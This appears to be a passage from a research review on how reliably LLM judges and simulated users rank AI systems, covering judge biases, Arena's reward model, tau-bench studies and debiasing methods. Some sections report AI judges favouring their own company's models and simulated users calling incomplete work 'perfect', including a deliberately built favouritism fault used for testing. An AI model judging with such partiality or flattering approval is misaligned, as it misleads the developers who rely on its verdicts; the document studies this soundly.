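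Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the results. They predicted the pattern found in earlier studies, that judges would often disagree with individual votes (a median kappa below 0.6) but would rank the systems much as the voters did (a median tau above 0.8). The judges did often disagree with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22, but their rankings matched the voters' less closely than predicted, with a median tau of 0.67.

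The five judges differed greatly. The table shows each judge's agreement with the voters and how much more often it favoured each company's models than the voters did, in percentage points. A negative number means the judge favoured them less often.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
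| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |

All five judges ranked the same nine systems, so a narrow range of quality cannot explain why their taus differed so much. Their preferences for particular companies probably explain much of the difference. The voters put Google and OpenAI models in the first four places and the three Anthropic models in the last three. Flash-Lite and Haiku favored the same companies as the voters, but more strongly, which widened the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking and left most of the order intact. Luna had the opposite preference and lifted the three lowest systems. Opus and Sonnet also lifted Anthropic's models,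 and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh.

A tau of 0.89 therefore does not show that Flash-Lite and Haiku are unbiased. If their preferences for these companies are fixed, they could do badly on a set of systems in which the voters liked Anthropic's models best. But they may instead share the voters' preferences and express them more decisively, like the judges in Gera and colleagues' study. In that case, their ranking would change with the voters'. Testing them on a new set of systems would show which is true.

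Self-preference does not explain all of the judges' preferences. Flash-Lite, Opus and Sonnet favoured their own companies' models, but Haiku marked down Anthropic's models and Luna favoured Anthropic's over OpenAI's.

The ranking alone would not have revealed these biases. Han and Kim simulated judges that made as many errors as the real ones, but at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With only nine systems, a moderately low tau can come from random errors or from a consistent preference, and more data would average out only the random errors.

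### How many verdicts a judge needs

A judge whose preferences suit the task can be more efficient than people. For each of the 23 pairs on which the voters had a clear preference, Han and Kim drew many random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts and looked for the smallest sample size that gave the voters' overall choice at least 95% of the time.

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reach the correct answer on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human voters needed 50 or more votes on eight pairs, even though human votes defined the correct answer. Voters differ in what they like, so a small group of them gives a noisier result than a consistent judge with similar tastes.

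For the other three judges, many pairs never converged because the judge preferred the other system or was close to indifferent. Han and Kim conclude that a developer would gain more from using a small set of human votes to choose a judge that suits the task than from collecting more verdicts from the same judge.

A model's price did not reliably predict how well it agreed with the voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite, two low-cost models, agreed with them more than Opus and Sonnet did on every measure. The larger models may give more weight to whether an answer is correct and less to how it looks, but Han and Kim did not test this explanation.

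### When two judges agree

Developers without human votes often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges. They counted a conclusion only when it was statistically significant, and checked it against the voters on the 23 clear pairs:

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Correct |
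|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, the share of correct conclusions rose from 80% with one judge to 90% when two agreed. All of the improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed six of its seven wrong conclusions but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite brought no improvement, because both were wrong about the same pair.

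Disagreement between judges is thus a useful warning that at least one is unreliable, but a result they agree on may still be wrong. If Haiku agrees with another judge, a developer cannot tell from that alone whether the other judge is as good as Flash-Lite or as poor as Luna. A majority vote of all five judges gave a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges achieved alone.

In 15.8% of the comparisons on which none of the three low-cost judges declared a tie, all three chose the response that the voter had rejected. If their disagreements with the voters had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but the overlap would also occur if some voters picked a response that most people would consider worse. Each comparison had only one vote, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. When Han and Kim combined the votes for each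 pair of systems, however, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion, so the second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the overlap.

### How far the preregistered result reaches

The test is coarse because it covers only nine systems, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.06. The human ranking is also less certain than Arena's public one. It rests on about 120 votes per pair, and the voters had no statistically significant preference on ten of the 33 pairs. In some of the reversals, the judge may therefore have correctly predicted what a larger group of voters would prefer.

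GPT-6 Luna's result is the hardest to interpret because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering. Its poor agreement may be due more to that setting than to the model. The result still matters to developers, who often turn reasoning off to save money, but it should not count as evidence about Luna in general. Without Luna, the median tau would have been 0.78, still just below the registered threshold.

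Han and Kim had also registered a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Claude judges. They explained that they had not opened an account with another hosting company. The prediction would have failed even with this judge included, because a perfect tau of 1 would have raised the median of the six judges only to 0.78.

The study also left out votes that declared a tie or rejected both responses, which makes agreement easier. This may help explain why Flash-Lite did so well, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash had a kappa of 0.17 and a Spearman correlation of 0.73 in *JudgeArena*, on votes from the same public release. Han and Kim also had twice as many comparisons as *JudgeArena* and fewer than half as many systems, so their rankings were less noisy.

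### A judge trained on the votes

Arena's AutoEval service avoids much of this problem because Arena trained its scoring model, a reward model, on millions of votes from the people whose votes it predicts. The service launched on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026).

For each request, the reward model estimates the probability that a voter would prefer the new system's response to another model's. Arena combines these simulated votes with the human votes for all the other models. The result is ready in under an hour, and Arena updates it when enough people have voted.

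Arena trained AutoEval's reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, then used it to score more than 40 models that came out later. The rank correlation with the eventual human results was above 0.98. Because a high correlation can hide errors among similar models, it helps that Arena also reported accuracy by the size of the gap between models. AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. Below 5 points, the human votes could not separate the models either.

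These gaps are very small. A lead of 10 points means that voters prefer the better model about 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 15 points means about 52.2%. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o as a judge was already losing much of its agreement with voters when the gap narrowed to around 40 points.

Arena's reward model has an advantage because it learned from the same population of voters, on the same kind of requests, that produce the reference ranking. Using a reward model is not enough by itself. Gera and colleagues tested eight reward models that other developers had trained, and their taus ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, much like those of the language models.

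Training on those votes directly reduces system-specific bias, because the reward model learns how much the voters care about length and any other habit that shows up often enough in the data. The remaining bias is mostly error on habits that are new or rare.

Arena reports that the reward model predicts individual votes 8% to 10% more accurately than frontier judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This improvement is modest given how closely the rankings match, which suggests that the remaining errors are spread fairly evenly across systems and average out over many requests instead of moving particular systems up or down.

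AutoEval's success is therefore weak support for the view that bias cancels. It shows that an evaluator can rank close systems correctly after its developers have trained much of the bias out, not that a biased judge's errors affect all systems equally. It also doesn't show that the top-ranked model gives the most accurate answers. If voters prefer a confident mistake, a reward model trained on their votes will learn to score it highly.

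The method is also hard to copy. Arena's image reward model alone needed more than 3 million comparisons, and few developers have that many votes from their own users. A company that makes software for nurses could use a model trained on Arena's votes, but it would be an off-the-shelf judge with the biases of Arena's voters, not those of nurses.

Even Arena has to keep retraining its reward model because, it notes, people's expectations change and the differences between leading models become subtler as the models improve. The test covered models released within about three months of the last training votes, so it does not show how quickly an older reward model would lose accuracy. Errors would be most likely for a new model with an unfamiliar style, because past votes would contain little evidence of whether people like that style.

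## Do simulated users rank agents as real users do?

A simulated user changes the work it helps to evaluate, whereas an LLM judge that reads finished responses does not. An evaluation with a simulated user can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order even if it judges all their work correctly.

### When customers leave out details

Suppose agent A completes 80% of its tasks no matter how much the customer reveals. Agent B completes 90% when the customer supplies every detail but only 50% when the customer withholds some, because B tends to guess instead of asking. If real customers withhold details half the time, B completes 70% of its tasks and A leads by 10 points. With a simulated customer that always supplies every detail, B completes 90% and leads by 10 points.

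If customers withhold details in a share w of conversations, B's success rate is 90 − 40w percent. The two agents tie when w is 25%:

| Conversations with withheld details | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the simulated customer) | 80% | 90% | B |
| 20% | 80% | 82% | B |
| 50% (real customers) | 80% | 70% | A |
| All | 80% | 50% | A |

A simulated customer that withholds details 20% of the time is more like real customers than one that always withholds them, yet it produces the wrong ranking of the agents, while the less realistic one produces the correct ranking. Ranking accuracy depends less on how closely a simulated user resembles real people than on whether the differences help one agent more than another.

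The bias in this example comes from the simulated customer, and it would remain even if a program checked the final state of the database, as in τ-bench, and got every pass and fail right. The simulated customer adds 20 points to B's score and nothing to A's. If missing details hurt both agents equally, the simulated customer would raise both scores by the same amount and the bias would be uniform.

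### How people and simulated users differ on τ-bench

Two research groups have had large numbers of people play the customers in τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, but less often with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those four models' trouble following the task instructions.

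In one of their examples, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed a name and postcode, was not sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, volunteered how it wanted the refund, and finished in three. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, but their counts show the same pattern. On a subset of 50 tasks, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5 mini. Across all the tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

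Asking the model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after mistakes. It then put 38% of its words in its first two messages, down from 43%, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people. Correcting one habit can therefore make another worse. The agent's success rates with the simulated user also moved further from its success rates with people. The test was small, and a better prompt might work.

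Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate task five times with a simulated user and took three at every success level from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The average success rate with the simulated user was therefore 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

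The difference between simulated and real users is larger on some groups of tasks than on average. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks it had completed in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first difference is probably due to luck in the original runs. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected true rate after five failures is about 14%. For the second group, the same calculation gives 57%, so luck explains little of the fall from 60% to 39%.

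The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 22 of the failures with simulated users and 11 of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 18 and 28, respectively.

A test with simulated users therefore mostly exposes agents that carry out clear requests badly, while a test with people depends more on whether the agent can recover when a customer misunderstands something or asks for the wrong thing. Two agents with different strengths could easily rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

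However, neither study shows that this happens, because people interacted with only one agent in each. The 14-point difference between people and the most favourable simulated user might be a uniform bias across agents. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated users. Their ranking of the simulated users by realism stayed much the same.

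Either study would have tested ranking if people had also talked to a second agent. Zhou and colleagues collected three human conversations for each task, or 495 in all. With another 495 for a second agent, they could have detected a difference in success rate of about 6 percentage points, and then checked whether the same agent also did better with each of the 31 simulated users.

### Changing the simulated customer

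Developers already use simulated customers to compare agents whose scores are much closer than that. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon describe how they trained an open model of that name. They ran it and three rivals on τ²-bench under the same conditions, with these success rates:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 85.3% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
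| Nemotron-3-Super | 86.4% | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 80.7% | 77.0% | 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 75.7% | 76.0% | 40.8% |

Nemotron leads Rufus-Air by 1.1 points in retail and 2 points in airline. Seshadri and colleagues moved one agent's success rate by up to 9 points just by changing the model that played the customer. A shift that large would reverse the retail ranking if it helped Rufus-Air only slightly more than Nemotron. Rufus-Air's 20.6-point lead in telecom is much safer, because the simulated customer would have to favour Rufus-Air by far more than 9 points to account for it. But the simulated customer also has more influence in telecom, where it operates its own tools.

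Training can give an agent an advantage specific to simulated customers. Rufus-Air's training data included AReaL-tau2-data, a public dataset partly generated by a Qwen model, and a later stage of tool-use training raised its retail score from 74.0% to 83.8%. Some of that improvement should carry over to people, since looking up orders and following company policy are useful with any customer. But an agent trained with customers who state their requests completely gets little practice in asking questions. If this affected one agent but not its rivals, simulated customers would overrate it. Measuring how much of the 9.8-point gain carries over to people would require testing the agent with them.

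Comparing scores from different reports is riskier still. Chang and colleagues also list a retail score of 62.6% for Qwen3.5, but they took it from another source. If that source used a different simulated customer, Rufus-Air's apparent 22.7-point lead includes the full effect of that difference.

The ranking of agents can be quite stable when they all face the same simulated customer. In GAUGE, replacing the Claude model that played the customer with a GPT model hardly changed the overall ranking of 25 agents. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on one model's quirks. But two simulated customers that both reveal everything would both wrongly rank agent B above agent A in the earlier example.

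### Nine assistants with real students and writers

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, from GPT-4o to Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. In about half of the conversations, the assistant tutored the person on a maths problem, and in the rest it helped them write an email, a story or a blog post. The crowdworkers then rated each interaction from 1 to 10.

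GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants. The plain simulated user imitated people poorly. Its tutoring messages averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for real users. Dou and colleagues therefore gave it a profile of each real user, which could include what the person knew, how they wrote and how they reacted to the assistant. In tutoring, the best profile reduced the average message to 24 words.

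Profiles also brought the ratings closer to people's. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A further comparison helps to separate the two jobs the language model was doing. When GPT-4o rated the conversations that real people had held, its correlation with their ratings was 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing:

| Who talked to the assistant | Tutoring | Writing |
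|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated user with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Simulated user without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o supplied the ratings in every row, so the drop in accuracy from one row to the next comes from the conversations. In tutoring, using a simulated student with a good profile lowered accuracy only slightly. In writing, the simulated user lowered accuracy more than the judge did, perhaps because a profile captures only part of a writer's background and preferences.

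Dou and colleagues calculated these correlations over 27 groups, one for each of the nine assistants at each of three difficulty levels in tutoring, or with each of three document types in writing. The correlations therefore don't directly measure how well the simulated users ranked the assistants. In tutoring, a simulated student can raise the correlation just by responding to difficulty as real students do. In the extreme case where difficulty alone determined people's ratings, a simulation that ordered the three levels correctly but ranked the assistants at random within each would still have an average correlation of 0.89.

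The writing results have a related weakness, because people gave all the assistants similar ratings except the two Phi-3 models. A simulation that separated those two from the other seven and ordered everything else at random would have an average correlation of about 0.52, almost as high as the 0.55 for the simulated user without a profile. Adding a profile raised the correlation to 0.70, which suggests that profiles help somewhat in distinguishing assistants within those two groups. But the wide gap between Phi-3 and the rest probably accounts for much of the agreement between simulated and real users.

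The profiles may also have leaked part of the answer, because Dou and colleagues extracted each one from the real conversation whose rating they were trying to reproduce. If a student kept asking a bad tutor for clarification, the profile would mention this habit, and the simulated student would then ask the same tutor for more clarification. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversation to draw on, so the improvement from 0.61 to 0.77 may be larger than a developer would see in practice.

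Noise in the human ratings, by contrast, makes the simulated users look worse than they are. In 35% of cases where two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. No simulation could have predicted all of these differences.

Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same profiles for each. This removes most of the leak, since the profiles no longer come from conversations with the assistant under test. But people had talked to fewer than half of these assistants, and the gaps between ratings were small. In writing, 17 of the 18 average interaction ratings were between 8.82 and 9.10, and Phi-3 Medium's was 5.57. A system-specific bias of a tenth of a point could reorder much of that list.

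### A simulated user with a favourite

A simulated user that is easier on one agent than on the others can be very hard to spot. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such favouritism to see whether existing tests would detect it. This group, from UCLA and Arena, is not the Zhou and colleagues who studied τ-bench.

The simulations started from real sessions in which people had worked with an agent to make something, such as a web app, a game or a logo. A language model wrote a profile of each person's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. The simulated user, GPT-5.6 Terra, sent the person's opening message to a new agent and continued from there for up to 30 messages. It could see the files the agent produced.

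For each of ten tests, the researchers ran a normal version of these sessions and one with a built-in fault. Some faults were crude, such as switching language after the first message, while others resembled known failings, such as stating all requirements at the start or approving broken work. In the favouritism test, they told the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback, while keeping the same goal and writing style.

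To rank the agents, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each of the user's reactions. An agent's satisfaction score was

accepted work + ended sessions − corrections − rejections

divided by the number of reactions. They compared the resulting order with a reference ranking. Favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks, and lowered Kendall's tau by 0.04 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08).

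Tau is a poor measure of this kind of damage because moving one agent leaves the order of all the others unchanged. In a ranking of nine agents, lifting one from third place to first would reverse only 2 of the 36 pairs and lower tau by at most 0.11, but it would change which agent a developer chose.

Three earlier sets of tests for simulated users failed to detect the favouritism, because none of their measures fell reliably when it was present. The tests came from SimulatorArena, the VISTA simulation toolkit, and SWE-Together, which recreates sessions between programmers and coding agents. Of all ten faults, SimulatorArena's and SWE-Together's tests each detected six, and VISTA's detected five. The researchers detected all ten with their own tests, but they had also designed the faults.

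SimulatorArena's measure narrowly failed to detect the bias. Tau for the ranking from its ratings of the agents fell by 0.03, almost as much as for the new measure, but the confidence interval just reached zero. The measures that examine conversations individually came much less close. The researchers replaced all of the favoured agent's normal conversations with biased ones and calculated how often each measure would score a normal set higher than a biased set. The best measure from the three earlier sets would be right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 99% for agreement with the reference ranking.

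This difference arises because some real customers are lenient, so a conversation with a lenient simulated customer looks natural. The bias appears only when one compares how the simulated customer treats different agents. Agreement with a reference ranking captures this, but it requires the ranking that a developer hopes to avoid collecting. It also needs a strong signal. When only a tenth of the favoured agent's conversations were biased, it was right 55% of the time.

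People had little success spotting the faults by reading the conversations either. When raters saw a normal and a faulty version side by side, they identified the faulty one 56% of the time overall, counting "unsure" as half correct. The figure was 53% for favouritism and 50% for users who stated all their requirements at the start, which is the fault in the example of agents A and B.

### Approving work that is not finished

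A simulated user that favours neither agent can still hide the difference between them by praising both. In one normal replay, the simulated user asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent drew the logo and banner and saved them as image files. Another produced only text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

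Many tests of simulated users also seem to reward undeserved praise like this. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told the simulated user to approve broken work, the combined scores from all three earlier sets of tests were higher for the resulting conversations than for the normal ones almost every time. A developer who chose a simulated user by those scores would tend to pick the one that was worse at telling good work from bad.

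### Lifelike users and accurate rankings

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also used their tests to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. Each score runs from 0 to 100. The ranking score averages how well the order of nine agents matches the reference (100 times tau) and how well the gaps between them match. The group score compares the simulated users' overall behaviour with real users' behaviour, for example how often they report bugs. The individual score measures how faithfully each replay keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

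| Simulated user | Ranking | Likeness as a group | Likeness to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method, with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

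SimulatorArena's simulated user ranked the agents best, with a tau of 0.67 (equivalent to reversing 6 of the 36 pairs of agents), but it was not the most lifelike. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users on both measures, but its tau was 0.44, equivalent to 10 reversed pairs. MIMESIS and τ²-bench's method had the second-highest score for likeness as a group and the two lowest taus.

Across the six simulated users, the ranking score is almost uncorrelated with likeness as a group and has a correlation of about 0.5 with likeness to the individual. Six is far too few to establish either figure, but the pattern makes sense. A simulated user that keeps a person's goal and requirements can detect when an agent has not met them. Matching the average number of words or questions does not help it judge the quality of the agent's work.

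The favouritism test shows the same problem more strikingly. In about 87% of random samples, the biased simulated users had a mix of reactions closer to real people's than the normal ones did, so by that measure adding favouritism made the simulation more realistic.

The difference between 0.67 and 0.44 could partly be chance. With only nine agents, tau has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically distinguishable from no relationship. SimulatorArena's method passes that threshold and Claude Sonnet 5 does not, but a difference of four pairs is too small to show that SimulatorArena's method would also do better with other agents.

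The reference ranking also has weaknesses. It is based on about 1,000 separate sessions with real users for each agent, much more data than most studies have, but those users did not rank or rate the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled their reactions, as it did those of the simulated users. If it tends to mislabel a certain kind of reply, such as a polite complaint, it could make the same mistake for both real and simulated users and produce agreement that would not appear with human labels.

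Another problem is that the satisfaction formula gives the agent a point when a user ends the session, whether the user has finished a game or given up in frustration. Simulated users rarely show real frustration, according to the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, so the same point may mean different things in the two rankings. A low tau in the table could therefore be partly due to a flaw in the reference.

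### Confirming the order with a smaller group of people

As a compromise, the τ-bench researchers recommend that developers compare many agents using simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

The cost of this check depends on the gap between the agents' success rates. Suppose two agents succeed with 80% and 70% of people, like A and B in the example. People would have to hold about 140 conversations with each agent for the difference to reach the usual 95% significance threshold. At the $5.33 that Dou and colleagues paid for a tutoring conversation, that would cost about $1,500. The same number of simulated conversations would cost about $25.

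To confirm a gap of 2 points, between 80% and 78%, people would need to hold nearly 3,200 conversations with each agent, at a total cost of about $34,000. So a developer can afford to confirm a wide gap, but perhaps not a narrow one.

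## Can ranking errors be found or corrected without human labels?

Most of the ranking errors so far were found using human votes or ratings, which developers hope to avoid collecting. Some researchers try to correct a ranking using only the models' verdicts, either by estimating and subtracting a known bias or by pooling several judges. Others argue that only human labels can show whether a ranking is right. Label-free methods catch some bad judges, but a judge's verdicts cannot show how much of a system's score comes from bias.

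### Two explanations for the same verdicts

To correct for a judge's taste for elaborate answers, an analyst would naturally add a style term to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the judge's comparisons cannot determine the size of that term. In their model, each item (an answer or a system) has a quality score θ and a fixed style feature x, such as 1 for elaborate and 0 for terse. If A appears first, the log-odds that the judge prefers it are

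θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

where c is the judge's taste for the style and κ is the advantage of appearing first. Now add δx to every item's quality, for any number δ, and subtract δ from c:

(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) + κ = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

The two changes cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before.

For example, suppose that terse system A has a quality of 2, elaborate system B has a quality of 1, and the judge adds 1.5 for elaboration. Ignoring position, the judge prefers B 62% of the time. It would do the same if it had no bias and B had a quality of 2.5, which would make B the better system. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two cases. The comparisons determine only each item's *apparent quality*, θ + cx, up to a constant, and κ, because the judge sees each pair in both orders.

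Xu and colleagues checked this by having four open-weight models compare answers in 48 sets. For every value of c they tried, they could find quality scores that fitted the verdicts equally well. This was still true when they collected 26 times as many comparisons.

The same algebra applies to biases other than style. If x marks the systems from the judge's own family, the judge's comparisons cannot separate a preference for that family from real superiority.

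The proof assumes that each item has one fixed style. A real system writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, so an analyst can estimate c by checking whether the judge favors that system's longer answers. But this estimate measures bias only if the longer answers are no better than the shorter ones, and the analyst cannot confirm that from the judge's verdicts either.

### When correcting for style helps

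An analyst who fits this model will still get a "debiased" score, because the model starts from an assumption about which values are likely (a *prior*), and the prior picks one of the possible explanations. In Xu and colleagues' version, the estimated bias is close to

c ≈ Cov(φ, x) / Var(x)

where φ is apparent quality. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, this is simply the average apparent quality of the elaborate answers minus that of the terse ones. The correction treats the whole difference as bias, so it assumes that elaborate and terse answers are equally good on average. If the stronger systems in a comparison also write more elaborately, the correction removes part of their real lead.

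In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and style grew, and it became harmful once the correlation passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60. The threshold depended mainly on how biased the judge was and how many items it compared.

Correcting for features such as length made results worse on one real dataset and better on another. SummEval is a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and people tended to rate the longer summaries higher. Correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the model found from 52% to 43%. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, and on one such subset a correction for length and format raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%. However, Xu and colleagues fitted that correction to human labels, so the result shows that the judge was biased but doesn't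 show that an analyst could have removed the bias without those labels.

The correction looked best in a test of fifteen judges. Each judge compared 30 short answers about the Moon, which the researchers had assembled from true and false statements so that exactly five were fully correct. They then padded about half of the answers with authoritative but empty clauses. The table shows the share of the five correct answers that ended up in the top five:

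| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction helped cheap judges a lot, and the strongest judges didn't need it. But the researchers had padded good and bad answers equally often, so the correction's assumption was true by design. The strong judges' perfect scores also came from an easy task with clear right answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one set. These judges may still be biased when they compare two good answers to an open question.

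### Trusted labels and paired answers

A developer can test the assumption with a small set of trusted comparisons. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials. However, the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. Useful corrections also often fail the test. With 40 trusted comparisons, a helpful correction passed only 59% of the time.

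The trusted comparisons can come from people or from a stronger judge. A stronger judge is cheaper than people, but then the test cannot detect a preference that both judges share.

Another remedy, which requires no human labels, is to show the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Both versions have the same quality, so the quality term θ drops out. The log-odds that the judge prefers the elaborate version are c + κ when it comes first and c − κ when it comes second, which average to c, the judge's bias toward elaboration. With 40 pieces of content in both versions, the verdicts gave strong evidence about the value of c. Comparisons between unpaired answers gave none, however many there were.

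However, c measures the judge's total reward for elaboration, including any that people would also give. In the experiment the extra clauses were empty, so any reward for them was bias. If users like some elaboration, a developer needs their votes on the same pairs to know how much of c to remove. Pairing also measures only the features that the developer thinks to vary.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) had judges criticise their own verdicts for a named bias and then judge again. For Gemma 4 26B, this raised accuracy on a test of verbosity bias from 76% to 92%. The test measured accuracy on individual verdicts, not whether the judge ranked systems correctly. The method also requires the developer to know which bias to name.

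### Pooling several judges

If judges have different biases, pooling their verdicts should cancel some of them. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ranked 66 language models by having models judge one another. To place a new model, the judges compare its answers with those of a model in the middle of the ranking, then repeat this in the upper or lower half until they find its place. They then compare it more closely with its neighbours. Votes from higher-ranked models count for more. No model votes on its own comparisons, which removes direct self-preference but not a preference for sibling models.

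The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Arena's. In a separate test on MT-bench prompts, the panel reached 0.956, compared with 0.938 for the best of three single judges and 0.815 for the worst. Correlations also rose as the panel grew from 8 to 16 to 26 judges.

The panel protects developers from choosing a bad judge, such as Llama 3 70B, the worst of the three, which tended to vote for itself and related models. But the panel is only slightly better than a good judge. Its 0.974 is also less impressive than it looks, because the 66 models differed widely in quality. MixEval, a benchmark that uses answer keys instead of judges, reached 0.965 on the same scale.

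The main objection to panels is that judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 short reasoning questions, each with answers from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6.

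The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of questions, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have matched it on about 94%. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

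Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat weaker version of the same pattern, in which ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. A developer who treats ten judges' votes on one comparison as ten independent observations will be far too confident in the result. This supports the warning from Han and Kim's test of replicating results with a second provider's judge.

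Some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable answers, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed and counted the majority answer as correct. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

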